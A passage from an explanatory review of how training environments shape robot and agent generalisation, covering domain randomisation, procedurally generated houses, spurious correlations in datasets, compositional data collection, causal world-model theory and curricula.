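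Four worlds are too few to establish this, since many other properties would put them in the same order, and the researchers call the evidence indicative. Their measure of planning is also rough. It counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so a world can get a high value just because the model often fails there. The results are better evidence against the common assumption that a realistic world is the safest choice. Household chores in ALFWorld look much more like real work than pushing a box around a grid does, but training on them hurt performance elsewhere more.

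The researchers then changed one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in about half of the training episodes. The task stayed the same. Average success in the other three worlds rose by 4.4 points after training in WebShop, which almost cancelled the damage, and by a little over one point after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban.

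The experiment is stronger evidence than the ranking because the worlds stayed the same. But it may show the value of learning to ignore distractions rather than of rich information. The choice of text also matters, because one of the researchers' examples, a shopping page on a monitor in a household task, would give the agent a glimpse of one of the test worlds.

The early demonstrations, which covered every world except Sokoban, had a large effect of their own. Without them, reinforcement learning in Sokoban cut success in WebShop by 56% relative to its starting value. With them, the drop was only 11%. But the model's Sokoban skills became more fragile. After training in WebShop, success in Sokoban rose by 2% relative to its starting value without the demonstrations and fell by 36% with them. For WebShop and ALFWorld, the demonstrations were just the model's own attempts, including failed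 ones, so they took little effort to produce. A team that spends most of its budget on one world could therefore protect skills in others by including a small amount of data from each.

### The case for buying new worlds anyway

The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need many worlds with different rules. It distinguishes three uses of a training budget: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new rules. The rules cover which actions exist, what they do, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. An agent that always practises under one set of rules can rely on a fixed strategy. If the rules keep changing, it has to work them out by acting, as it will have to in an unfamiliar world.

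They also propose a test for whether a world is really new. Let P(history | π, E) be the probabilities of everything policy π might observe, do and receive as feedback in world E. The difference between two worlds is

d(E, E′) = the largest distance between P(history | π, E) and P(history | π, E′) over a chosen set of policies π

If d is zero, none of those policies could reveal a difference between the worlds, so spending part of the budget on the second would be a waste even if its program is completely different. But a large d doesn't make a world useful, because two of Zhu and colleagues' games can be easy to tell apart and still require the same skills, or require conflicting changes to the network.

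Much of the evidence cited for adding environments concerns new tasks or scenes under familiar rules. *SPADE* (2026) reviews several projects and concludes that more environments improve generalisation. One of those projects generated 3,255 command-line tasks for agents, and gains grew with the number of tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, that probably counts as adding tasks, as do Lin and colleagues' new rooms. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes adding scenarios to one family of environments from adding new families. Fang, Cai and colleagues, in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, claim more broadly that an agent's range of skill with software tools is closely tied to the variety of environments it trained in.

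The robot bodies are better support for Zhang and colleagues, because a new body changes what each action does. But those robots all had the same task, and the network received a description of each body, so it didn't have to infer the new rules. The 200 games come closer to what Zhang and colleagues recommend, but there the benefit reversed after 40 to 60 games. That result doesn't refute their recommendation, because the model was small and a general ability to work out new rules may appear only with far more worlds. In Raventós and colleagues' regression problems, the general method became dominant only after more than 16,000 tasks.

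The opposite strategy is to put the whole budget into one detailed world. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Surge AI built the world and ran the study. The world simulates customer support at a computer parts shop, with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. After one pass through 1,000 training tasks, a model with 357 billion parameters solved 36.76% of new tasks in the same world, up from 25.37%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of customer service and tool use.

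Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of their world, but they did not train the same model in a plainer one for comparison. Their outside tests also required skills similar to those practised in training, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents moved between shopping, puzzles and chores. The difference in model size may also matter.

For the cup robot, it is safest to spend the budget on more kitchens and more cups until scores in new kitchens stop rising. Before adding another job, such as folding laundry, the designer can run a small version of Zhu and colleagues' comparison by training one policy on cups, one on laundry and one on both, with the same amount of practice per job, and testing each in unfamiliar homes. If the joint policy does worse than the separate ones, a separate policy for laundry may be a better use of the money than more practice at both jobs.

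## Randomising appearance and physics

Another kitchen may be expensive, but a simulator can change the colour of the counter or the weight of the cup at almost no cost. Domain randomisation uses such changes to prepare a policy for a real robot and a real room whose exact properties the designer doesn't know. For the cup robot, the steps are:

1. List what may differ between the simulator and reality, such as textures, lighting, camera position, masses, friction, sensor noise and the delay between a command and the movement.
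2. Choose a range for each item, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for friction.
3. Draw a new value from every range at the start of each episode and usually keep it until the episode ends.
4. Train one policy on all these episodes without telling it the values.

The effect of randomising a parameter depends on whether the parameter matters for the task. The colour of the counter doesn't affect how the robot should move. If it changes in every episode, a policy that relies on it gets less reward, so the policy learns to ignore it. Friction does matter, but the robot can't see it, as with the wet glass. The policy therefore needs either a single movement that works acceptably across the range of friction or a memory from which it can infer the friction.

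### A cup on an unknown counter

Suppose the robot has to push a cup along a counter to a mark. A cup that leaves the gripper at speed v slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Half of the simulated counters have μ = 0.2 and the other half have μ = 0.8. The starting distance varies, so the cup's position gives no clue to the friction. The robot can't pull the cup back, so it must not overshoot.

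A policy without memory acts only on the remaining distance, and it is safe only if it always pushes as though the counter were slippery. If the mark is 50 cm away, one push is enough on a slippery counter. On a rough one, each push covers a quarter of the remaining distance, which leaves 50 × 0.75ⁿ cm after n pushes, so the robot needs 12 pushes to get within 2 cm.

A policy with memory can begin with the same push. If the cup stops after 12.5 cm, the counter must be rough, and the robot can choose the right speed for its second push. Engineers use the term "system identification" for estimating physical properties from measurements. The policy does this implicitly, because remembering how far the cup slid leads to more reward.

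### From random textures to a Rubik's cube

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from one camera image. The training images were crude simulations in which every surface had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, and the camera, lights and other objects on the table also varied. On real images, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

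Performance got much worse with fewer than 1,000 textures. When Tobin and colleagues left objects other than the target out of the training images, the average error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Fixing the simulated camera in place had a smaller effect, raising the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 cm.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised physics for an arm that pushes a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value) and the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5). On the real arm, a policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, and one without memory succeeded in 67% of 12. With so few trials, that difference could be due to chance. The benefit of randomisation is much clearer, since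 a policy trained without it failed all ten trials.

Peng and colleagues also trained policies with memory, holding a different property fixed in each. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The time between actions and sensor noise seemed to matter most on this robot, and a design that randomised only masses and friction would have left them out.

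Both teams chose their ranges by hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) instead used an algorithm to adjust the ranges during training. In their method, automatic domain randomisation, each physical parameter starts at a single value based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and records how well the policy does. It moves that edge outwards if the average result is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

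They first compared the methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another. The score is the number of successes in a row, up to 50. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, the averages were 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. A policy with still wider ranges reached 32.0 on the real hand, but it also trained for longer and on more computers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ranges alone.

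For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software chose the moves and the policy carried them out. The best policy completed a full sequence of 43 turns and flips in two of ten trials, and at least half of the sequence in six. It relied on sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. With only cameras, the system never completed the sequence in ten trials. The policies were trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

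Akkaya and colleagues also looked for implicit system identification. In simulation, the policy's first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. Awkward starting positions may explain part of this improvement, but flips also slowed for a while when the researchers erased the policy's memory mid-trial. A small separate network could predict from that memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The policy had apparently kept track of the cube's size, which affected the task more than its mass did.

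### Measuring each factor

Recent robots still train with many randomised parameters. The walking robot in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) trains with varying gravity, motor strength and friction, random pushes, and delays of up to 60 milliseconds in its measurements of the ground. The kitchen robot in *SimVLA* (2026) trains with its camera tilted by up to five degrees. Designers usually vary all the parameters at once, so we can't tell from a list of them which ones help.

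Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, varied them separately. They trained a vision-language-action model on simulated demonstrations of five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls. The whole study included more than 10,000 trials on real robots. The table gives real success rates averaged over the five tasks.

| Randomised in training | Real success (%) |
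|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 |
| Other objects on the table | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.9 |
| Background textures | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 20.8 |
| Table height | 26.6 |
| All five | 37.8 |

Randomising table height and camera position helped most, although neither was deliberately varied in the real tests. Jin and colleagues think that varying them strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. The simulated table and camera may also not have quite matched the real ones, so a policy trained on one exact geometry would reach slightly too high or too low. Extra objects helped much less than in Tobin and colleagues' experiment, probably because only some of the real tests involved clutter.

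Drawing new values for every camera frame instead of every episode raised success further, from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for textures, but by less than a percentage point for lighting. This wouldn't suit friction, because a policy with memory couldn't infer a value that changes at every step. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) holds some errors constant for a whole episode and redraws others at every step.

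The learning method mattered as much as the randomisation. In a separate comparison, a slightly modified model succeeded in 5.6% of real trials after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning in a simulator without randomisation raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%.

### When theory promises success

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked when a policy trained only in random simulations must do well in reality. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which matches the real world exactly, and assume that training finds the policy with the best average return over the set. Their "sim-to-real gap" is the policy's regret in the real world. In an episode of H steps, the worst possible gap is proportional to H. For a policy with memory, they prove that it is at most of order

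D√(M³ H log(MH))

where D bounds the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks as episodes get longer, because the policy spends a smaller share of its time working out which world it is in. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only with a power of log H.

Without memory, the policy can't identify which world it is in, and in the worst case it keeps losing reward at every step. The guarantee also fails if mistakes are irreversible, because D is then unlimited. For example, a robot that tests the friction of a wet glass by dropping it can't undo the damage if the glass breaks.

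Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so the chance of drawing the exact real value is zero. Chen and colleagues' bound for this case is roughly proportional to

√H / ν

plus a small term for the remaining mismatch, where ν is the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. Widening the ranges to include the real world makes ν positive, but widening them further makes it smaller. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges divides ν by about 1,000. (For a similar reason, randomisation may do little to correct a proxy goal if the levels that reveal it are rare.) The bound describes the worst case, and Peng and colleagues' arm worked with 95 random parameters. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds also assume a finite set of possible actions or something stricter, while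 most robots choose from a continuous range.

### Choosing the ranges

When ranges are too narrow, a policy does well in simulation and fails on the robot, as happened with the hand-chosen ranges for turning the block. Ranges may also become outdated. An earlier OpenAI policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues retested it after the equipment changed.

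Ranges that are too wide tend to cause problems even in simulation. The policy may move slowly and cautiously even when every parameter has its normal value, or it may fail to learn at all. Akkaya and colleagues found that new policies trained with fixed ranges took longer to learn when the ranges were wider, and they suspect that sufficiently wide ranges would make a difficult task impossible to learn from scratch. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* avoids this by starting all ranges at zero width and widening them by 1% of their final size whenever the robot finishes an episode without falling and stays close to the requested speed.

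*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compares three sets of randomisation ranges for a walking humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so a test of turning alone would have missed the difference.

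A designer can narrow the ranges by sending the robot known commands, recording its movements, and searching for the simulator parameters that best reproduce them. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested how much this helps in swinging up a pendulum, using a second simulator in place of a real pendulum. The learner did not know the mass or length of the pendulum in the second simulator. Without measurements, training at the assumed values gave an average score of 771 (lower is better). Training over a wide range that included the true values hardly helped, giving 749. After ten measurement episodes, training at the estimated values lowered the score to 344, but randomising widely around the estimates made it worse again.

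This setting strongly favours measurement because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator could match the "real" pendulum perfectly. Real robots have loose gears and other effects that a simulator may lack. Rizvi and Tomar also don't mention giving their policy memory, which might have helped it cope with the wide range. Wide ranges did help when they made the initial assumptions less accurate and took no measurements.

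*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring first and then randomising what remains uncertain, using plausible combinations of values. If a simulator picks a cup's weight without regard to how full the cup looks, the policy learns to ignore a useful clue. Measurement isn't always necessary, though. Choi and colleagues largely did without it in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* because their arm's controller compensated for gravity and reached most target positions accurately.

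Some mismatches between simulation and reality appear only on the real robot. When *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran its final policy on a real humanoid, the ankles were too stiff. *HuMBLE* added uneven ground to the simulation to reduce the problem, but began training on a flat floor so that the robot could first learn to move in the style of its human examples.

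## Arranging objects and the relations between them

Domain randomisation usually samples each property of a level independently, but people keep related objects together in their homes, such as pans near stoves and cups near sinks. Two training worlds can contain the same objects and still give a robot different clues about where things are.

A robot can use such regularities to search. Suppose a kitchen has ten surfaces. In half of all homes the cup is by the sink, and in the rest it is equally likely to be on any of the other nine (invented figures). A robot that searches in random order checks 5.5 surfaces on average. One that starts at the sink and then tries the others at random checks

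0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5

If a particular owner never leaves cups by the sink, starting there raises the average number of places searched only from 5.5 to 6, so the habit does little harm as long as the robot keeps looking. But a robot that has only ever found cups by the sink may not have learned to look anywhere else.

### Houses made by rules and houses made by people

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that generates houses using rules about how homes are usually arranged. The program draws a floor plan, then adds doors, lights, furniture and small objects. Each kind of object has annotations for where it belongs. For example, a sofa can go in a living room but not a bathroom, and a fridge stands against a wall. The program also places some objects as a group, such as a dining table with four chairs. With 1,633 object models, it produced 10,000 houses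 in an hour on one workstation.

To test the effect of the number of houses, Deitke and colleagues trained agents to find named objects in 10 to 10,000 houses, stopping each agent when it reached 80% success in training. They then tested the agents in other worlds without further training. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Training houses | Single rooms from an older simulator | Houses designed by artists | Scanned real homes |
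|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 42.0 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 53.0 | 17.2 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 64.9 | 27.0 | 9.7 |

Training in more houses steadily improved performance in the single rooms, which share object models with the generated houses. In scanned real homes, the agent trained in 10,000 houses did no better than the one trained in 100. Further training in real scans raised a similar agent's success rate there from 9% to 53%, which suggests that generated houses are useful for initial training but don't adequately replace real homes.

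Khanna and colleagues suspected that the generated houses were too unlike real ones. Their own collection has 211 houses, most of them copies of real homes that estate agents made with interior design software. In the comparison described earlier, training in 122 of these worked better than training in all 10,000 generated houses. They also trained agents in 122 generated houses with a similar spread of floor areas. Those agents succeeded in 9.33% of attempts in scanned homes, compared with 19.15% for agents trained in the human-designed houses, so neither floor area nor the number of houses can explain the gap.

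To compare arrangements directly, the researchers counted how often 28 kinds of object stood within a metre of one another. The human-designed houses were clearly closer to scanned homes than the generated ones were, though both rank correlations were low (0.219 and 0.083). The human-designed houses also had about as many objects as the scanned homes (330 per house, against 75 in the generated ones), and images of them looked more like images of real homes. Any of these differences could have produced the better transfer. The advantage disappeared once the agents had also trained in scanned homes, after which both groups succeeded about 48% of the time.

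These experiments are several years old, and generators have changed since. According to the survey *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), hand-written rules ultimately limit programs such as ProcTHOR. A programmer can write a rule that chairs go with tables, but real homes have thousands of such patterns, and nobody has listed them.

### Layout alone

SceneBloom, the system behind the furniture experiment at the start, gets its arrangements from pictures instead. One model divides a room into areas, such as a place to eat, and an image generator draws the furniture in each. Other software converts the drawings to 3D and removes overlaps, using a list of relations to preserve, such as "the chair faces the table".

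The comparison with scrambled furniture suggests that arrangement matters, but a second comparison complicates this result. Liu and colleagues also trained agents in scans of real homes, whose arrangements are realistic by definition. Averaged over different numbers of houses, training in the generated houses raised success in unfamiliar real homes by 5.6 points, 1.7 times as much as training in the scans. The scans therefore added about 3.3 points, hardly more than the scrambled houses. If realistic arrangement were all that mattered, the scans should have done at least as well as the generated houses.

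One possible reason is that agents completed more of their searches in the generated houses, where 91.9% of training episodes ended because the agent decided to stop, compared with 75.0% in the scans. Khanna and colleagues point out that scans also tend to have holes in walls and missing pieces of furniture. A training world may need both realistic arrangements and searches that an agent can finish early in training.

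Layout has little effect on agents that already navigate well. Liu and colleagues took a pretrained agent that found unfamiliar kinds of object in 48.26% of attempts in real homes. A little more training in realistic rooms raised this to 48.57%, while training in scrambled rooms lowered it to 48.15%. When they added tall wardrobes that blocked the view, the figures were 49.50% with realistic furniture around the wardrobes and 48.34% with scrambled furniture. This last difference, about ten of the 864 test episodes, suggests that arrangement matters more when the agent can't see the object from the door, but it is too small to establish this.

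An agent can also fail when the objects in a familiar home are rearranged. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) show an agent that reaches the fridge in a training apartment but fails to reach it from the same starting place after the furniture and other objects are moved. This is one illustrated case with no success rates, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. Measuring their frequency properly would require rearranging each of many homes several times while keeping everything else the same.

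### When colour and side can't be told apart

Some regularities come from habits that will continue after training, and others from the way somebody set up the training levels. Suppose every level has a red cup and a blue cup, and the robot must fetch the red one. In 1,000 training levels, the red cup is always on the left:

| | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 1,000 | 0 |
| Blue cup | 0 | 1,000 |

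The rules "take the red cup" and "take the cup on the left" both succeed every time, so the robot can't learn from these levels which one is right. More levels of the same kind wouldn't help. If the robot comes to pursue the left side for its own sake, the left side has become a proxy goal.

One level with the red cup on the right would logically be enough to rule out "take the cup on the left", but a learning algorithm responds to average reward, and one level in 1,000 changes the average by a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose also that the robot's camera identifies the red cup correctly only 95% of the time. The table shows how often each rule then succeeds in training.

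| Levels with the red cup on the right | Always take the left cup | Follow the colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |

When fewer than 5% of levels are mixed, the wrong rule of always going left earns more reward. Combining the two clues doesn't help. If 1% of levels are mixed and the camera reports the red cup on the right, the report is wrong about 84% of the time, so the robot still does best by going left. In a home where the red cup is equally often on either side, always going left succeeds 50% of the time, while following the camera succeeds 95%.

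In this example, the robot benefits from using the harder clue only when the share of mixed levels exceeds that clue's error rate. A designer can add mixed levels, show the existing ones more often, or make the colour easier to see. The network may memorise a handful of repeated levels as exceptions, so the mixed levels should differ in other ways, such as lighting and background.

### Shortcuts in combined robot datasets

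Large robot datasets can have the same problem even if nobody planned it. Many laboratories contributed to Open X-Embodiment's more than one million recordings, using their own robots, rooms and cameras. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that each component dataset varies little and that the datasets barely overlap in appearance. A policy can therefore use the background to identify the laboratory and predict the task. When Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different component dataset.

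They measure how strongly two features u and v go together with normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a feature in bits, and I is how much knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about the other. Ī is 0 when the features are independent and 1 when each determines the other. In the cups example, Ī for colour and side is 1 with no mixed levels, 0.92 when 1% of levels are mixed, 0.53 at 10% and 0 at 50%.

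Now let u be the task and v the camera position, and combine two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera positions. If tasks and camera positions are independent within each dataset, then

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of both features in both datasets. With one task and one camera position per laboratory, C = 0 and Ī = 1. With four equally common tasks and eight camera positions in each, C = 2 × (2 + 3) = 10 and Ī falls to about 0.29. But the camera position still reveals which laboratory made the recording, so I itself stays at one bit. Variety within each laboratory makes this clue less informative relative to everything else the policy has to learn. Only shared tasks or camera positions can remove it.

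Results from simulation were largely consistent with this account. Xing and colleagues trained policies on two groups of recordings, each with its own object positions and range of camera positions, then tested them with each group's object positions paired with the other group's camera positions. The policies never succeeded when there was little variety within each group and a large distance between the groups. More variety or a smaller distance raised success above zero for all three kinds of policy tested, although varying the object's position didn't help the one policy that received no language instructions.

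Adding camera positions made one policy perform worse on swapped pairings because each viewpoint now identified a single task. Its success rate dropped to zero when the number of positions rose from two to ten, with a different one for every task.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real robot arm. In the training recordings, one camera showed the arm handling one object and a second camera showed it handling another. When they tested the robot with the pairings swapped, it often went for the object previously paired with the camera instead of the one named in the instruction, and it succeeded 20% of the time. They then added recordings of a third object from both cameras. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%, even though the training data still included no recordings of those pairings.

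If the three objects were equally common, adding the third would have lowered Ī from 1 to about 0.52, so the robot improved a great deal while object and camera were still strongly linked. The new recordings also gave the robot more training data overall, so a fairer comparison would have added the same number of recordings of the first two objects. In another test, the researchers collected no new demonstrations but used an image model to redraw each recording from the other camera's position, and success rose to 55%.

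### Covering combinations without recording them all

The number of combinations grows quickly. If five factors each have four values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and nobody wants to rearrange a kitchen that often. In general, N factors with k values each have kᴺ combinations, but a designer can include every single value with a number of changes roughly proportional to kN. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several ways of doing this. With two factors, such as the cup (A to D) and the height of the counter (1 to 4), three of them are:

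- L: change one factor at a time and always return to the starting value of the other. This gives A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, A3 and A4.
- Stair: change the factors in turn and keep each change. This gives A1, B1, B2, C2, C3, D3 and D4.
- Diagonal: change everything at once. This gives A1, B2, C3 and D4.

They first tested these strategies in simulation, with ten values per factor. For pairs of factors, 20 changes under any of the three strategies were enough to train a policy that succeeded almost as often as one trained on all 100 combinations. This is surprising for Diagonal, which ties each value of one factor to a single value of the other, just as the red cup was tied to the left. Perhaps the policy gained little from the tie because it could see both factors directly, and memorising ten pairings is harder than memorising two. When all five factors varied, only Stair did much better than choosing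 combinations at random.

Gao and colleagues trained a real robot arm to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen, varying the fork, its position, the container, and the table's height and surface. The L and Stair strategies each covered 16 of the 1,024 combinations, with ten demonstrations of each combination. They tested the L policy in 90 new settings, each combining two changes it had seen only separately. It succeeded in 59, compared with 22 for a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations without variation.

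Both policies had also trained on BridgeData V2, a large set of earlier robot recordings. Without it, the L policy succeeded in only 28 settings. So the lower-effort strategies aren't enough on their own to teach a robot to combine factors, at least with 160 demonstrations.

Some pairs of factors were much harder than others. The policy handled eight of nine new pairings of a fork with a table height, but only two of nine new pairings of a fork position with a table height. Fork position and table height both change how the arm has to reach, so a new combination of them requires a new movement. A new table surface mostly changes the camera image. Gao and colleagues suggest recording more combinations of the factors that affect movement.

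A designer could also use an orthogonal array, a tool from statistics, to cover every combination of values for any two factors. With five factors of four values each, 16 settings are enough for each such combination to appear exactly once. Four of the five factors change at every step, however, which makes 60 changes instead of Stair's 15. Gao and colleagues didn't test this design, but it may be worth the effort when changing a factor only means swapping a cup.

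In two kitchens the robot had never worked in, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the L policy in 24, and the policy without variation in one. The difference between Stair and L could be due to chance, but both beat the policy without variation by more than chance can explain, and they needed no additional demonstrations to do so.

### What robustness requires an agent to know

A robot that copes with every rearrangement seems to need some grasp of why things are where they are. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a formal version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the outcome.

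A local change to the world replaces the value v of one variable with f(v), without looking at any other variable. Moving every cup half a metre to the left is an example. Changes can also be mixed, so that each happens with some probability. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture. Someone who knows the utility and can observe the agent's policy under each mixture can then reconstruct the part of the network that affects the utility, with errors of at most

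|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

P is the true probability and P′ the reconstructed one. The bound γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If δ is above zero, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot may look in one place for a cup, either by the sink or on the table. When the dishwasher is full, the cup is by the sink with an unknown probability p, which is above one half. An experimenter announces a mixture: with probability q she fills the dishwasher, and otherwise she puts the cup on the table. The cup is then by the sink with probability qp, so a perfect robot switches from the table to the sink when

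qp = 1/2, or p = 1/(2q)

If the robot switches at q = 5/7, then p = 0.7. The experimenter learns this from the robot's choices alone. If she repeats the procedure with an empty dishwasher and gets a different p, she also knows that the dishwasher affects where the cup is.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change anything else that affects the utility. Looking by the sink doesn't move the cup.
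- No single policy is best in every version of the world, since such an agent would have no need to adapt.
- The agent does well under all mixtures of local changes to all the relevant variables, including those it can't observe.
- It may be told which change has occurred.
- The world isn't one of the rare cases in which effects cancel exactly.

The first assumption excludes most robots, because they move cups and open cupboards. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result without it. The method in their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, needs a perfect agent and a complete list of variables. It also assumes the direct effects of the agent's actions are known, so it doesn't recover what happens when the robot pushes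 a cup.

*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that a real robot has to notice changes through its sensors, while the agent in the theorem is told about them directly. Richens and Everitt argue that being told only makes the task easier, so an agent that manages without it must know at least as much. That is correct, but few agents could manage without being told. In the example, a robot that doesn't know q can't switch at the right point.

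The other objection is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An experimenter can reconstruct a causal model from the robot's choices, but the robot's network need not represent that model in a separate part or use one when it acts. Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy carries the same information as the model, so the objection is mainly to the phrase "world model" in their title.

For someone designing a training world, the more important limit is that the theorem assumes the agent is already robust. It doesn't show that training in varied levels will make it so. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this, and add that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leaves undetermined, as in the 1,000 levels with the red cup on the left. We also can't conclude much from the theorem about the navigation agents described above. Even the best of them fail in almost half of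 their attempts in unfamiliar real homes, so they are far from low regret.

Designers may be able to include exceptions to the usual arrangement without scrambling the whole house. Most training kitchens can keep their cups near the sink, as most homes do. In some kitchens, the designer can move only the cups, and in others only the dishwasher or the table. The robot can then still learn where to look first for a cup, and it gets evidence about which objects the cup's position depends on.

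## Ordering experience in stages

A designer who has chosen a set of levels can still vary their order. A curriculum is a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar and Peng, 2020) illustrates the idea with Quick Chess, a series of subgames that lead up to the full game.

Order can matter in two ways. An agent may be unable to learn from a hard level until it has practised easier ones. What it learns early can also change what it learns later, even when the designer meant the early stage only as preparation.

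### When reward is too rare to learn from

Suppose fetching a cup takes ten steps, such as opening the cupboard and closing the gripper, and an untrained robot gets each step right independently with probability 0.5. If it gets a reward only when all ten are right, it will get one in every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average.

The designer can instead start the robot with its open gripper already around the cup, so that only the last step remains. Half of its attempts now earn a reward. Once it has mastered that step, it starts one step earlier and again has only one step to guess. The first reward takes about two attempts in each of the ten stages, or about 20 in total.

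Training time won't shrink by the same factor, because the robot needs many rewards to learn a step, and even without stages its success rate would rise as it learned. The benefit of stages also depends on how reliably the robot performs the steps it has already learned. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of reward at the start of the tenth stage is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%. At 99%, the chance is about 46%.

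Animal trainers call this kind of teaching shaping. A laboratory mouse may learn to use a water port before it learns which light predicts water. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, worked out mathematically how much time it saves a simple simulated learner. The learner makes T two-way choices per episode and updates its network only if all T are correct. The full task combines several component skills, and the learner also has to discover how much weight to give each one. Learning a single component on its own takes a time roughly proportional to

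2^(T−2) / (T − 2)

If the learner goes straight to a full task with two components, this time is multiplied by about

1 / (a₁² + a₂²)

where a₁ is the weight the learner initially gives the first component times the weight it should have, and a₂ is the same for the second. If both are 0.125, the factor is 32. With staged training it is about 2, one for each component, plus a usually shorter stage for learning to combine them. Staging helped most when episodes were long and the initial weights were poor. It also let the learner succeed at some levels of random noise that made direct training fail.

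In this model, learning time still grows exponentially with T under staged training, because practising one component takes as many correct choices in a row as the full task. The ten-step example avoids this growth only because its early stages are shorter. A designer therefore gains more from starting the robot near its goal than from simplifying each decision in an equally long task. The model gives each component a separate network and combines them by a weighted sum, so its exact factors won't apply to a robot.

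### Robots that move up a level

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a curriculum modelled on video games to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. About 4,000 simulated copies practised at once on flat, sloped and rough ground, stairs and scattered obstacles. Steps rose from 5 to 20 cm over the levels, and slopes from 0 to 25 degrees. Each copy followed three rules:

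- If it walked off the edge of its 8-metre square of terrain, it moved up a level.
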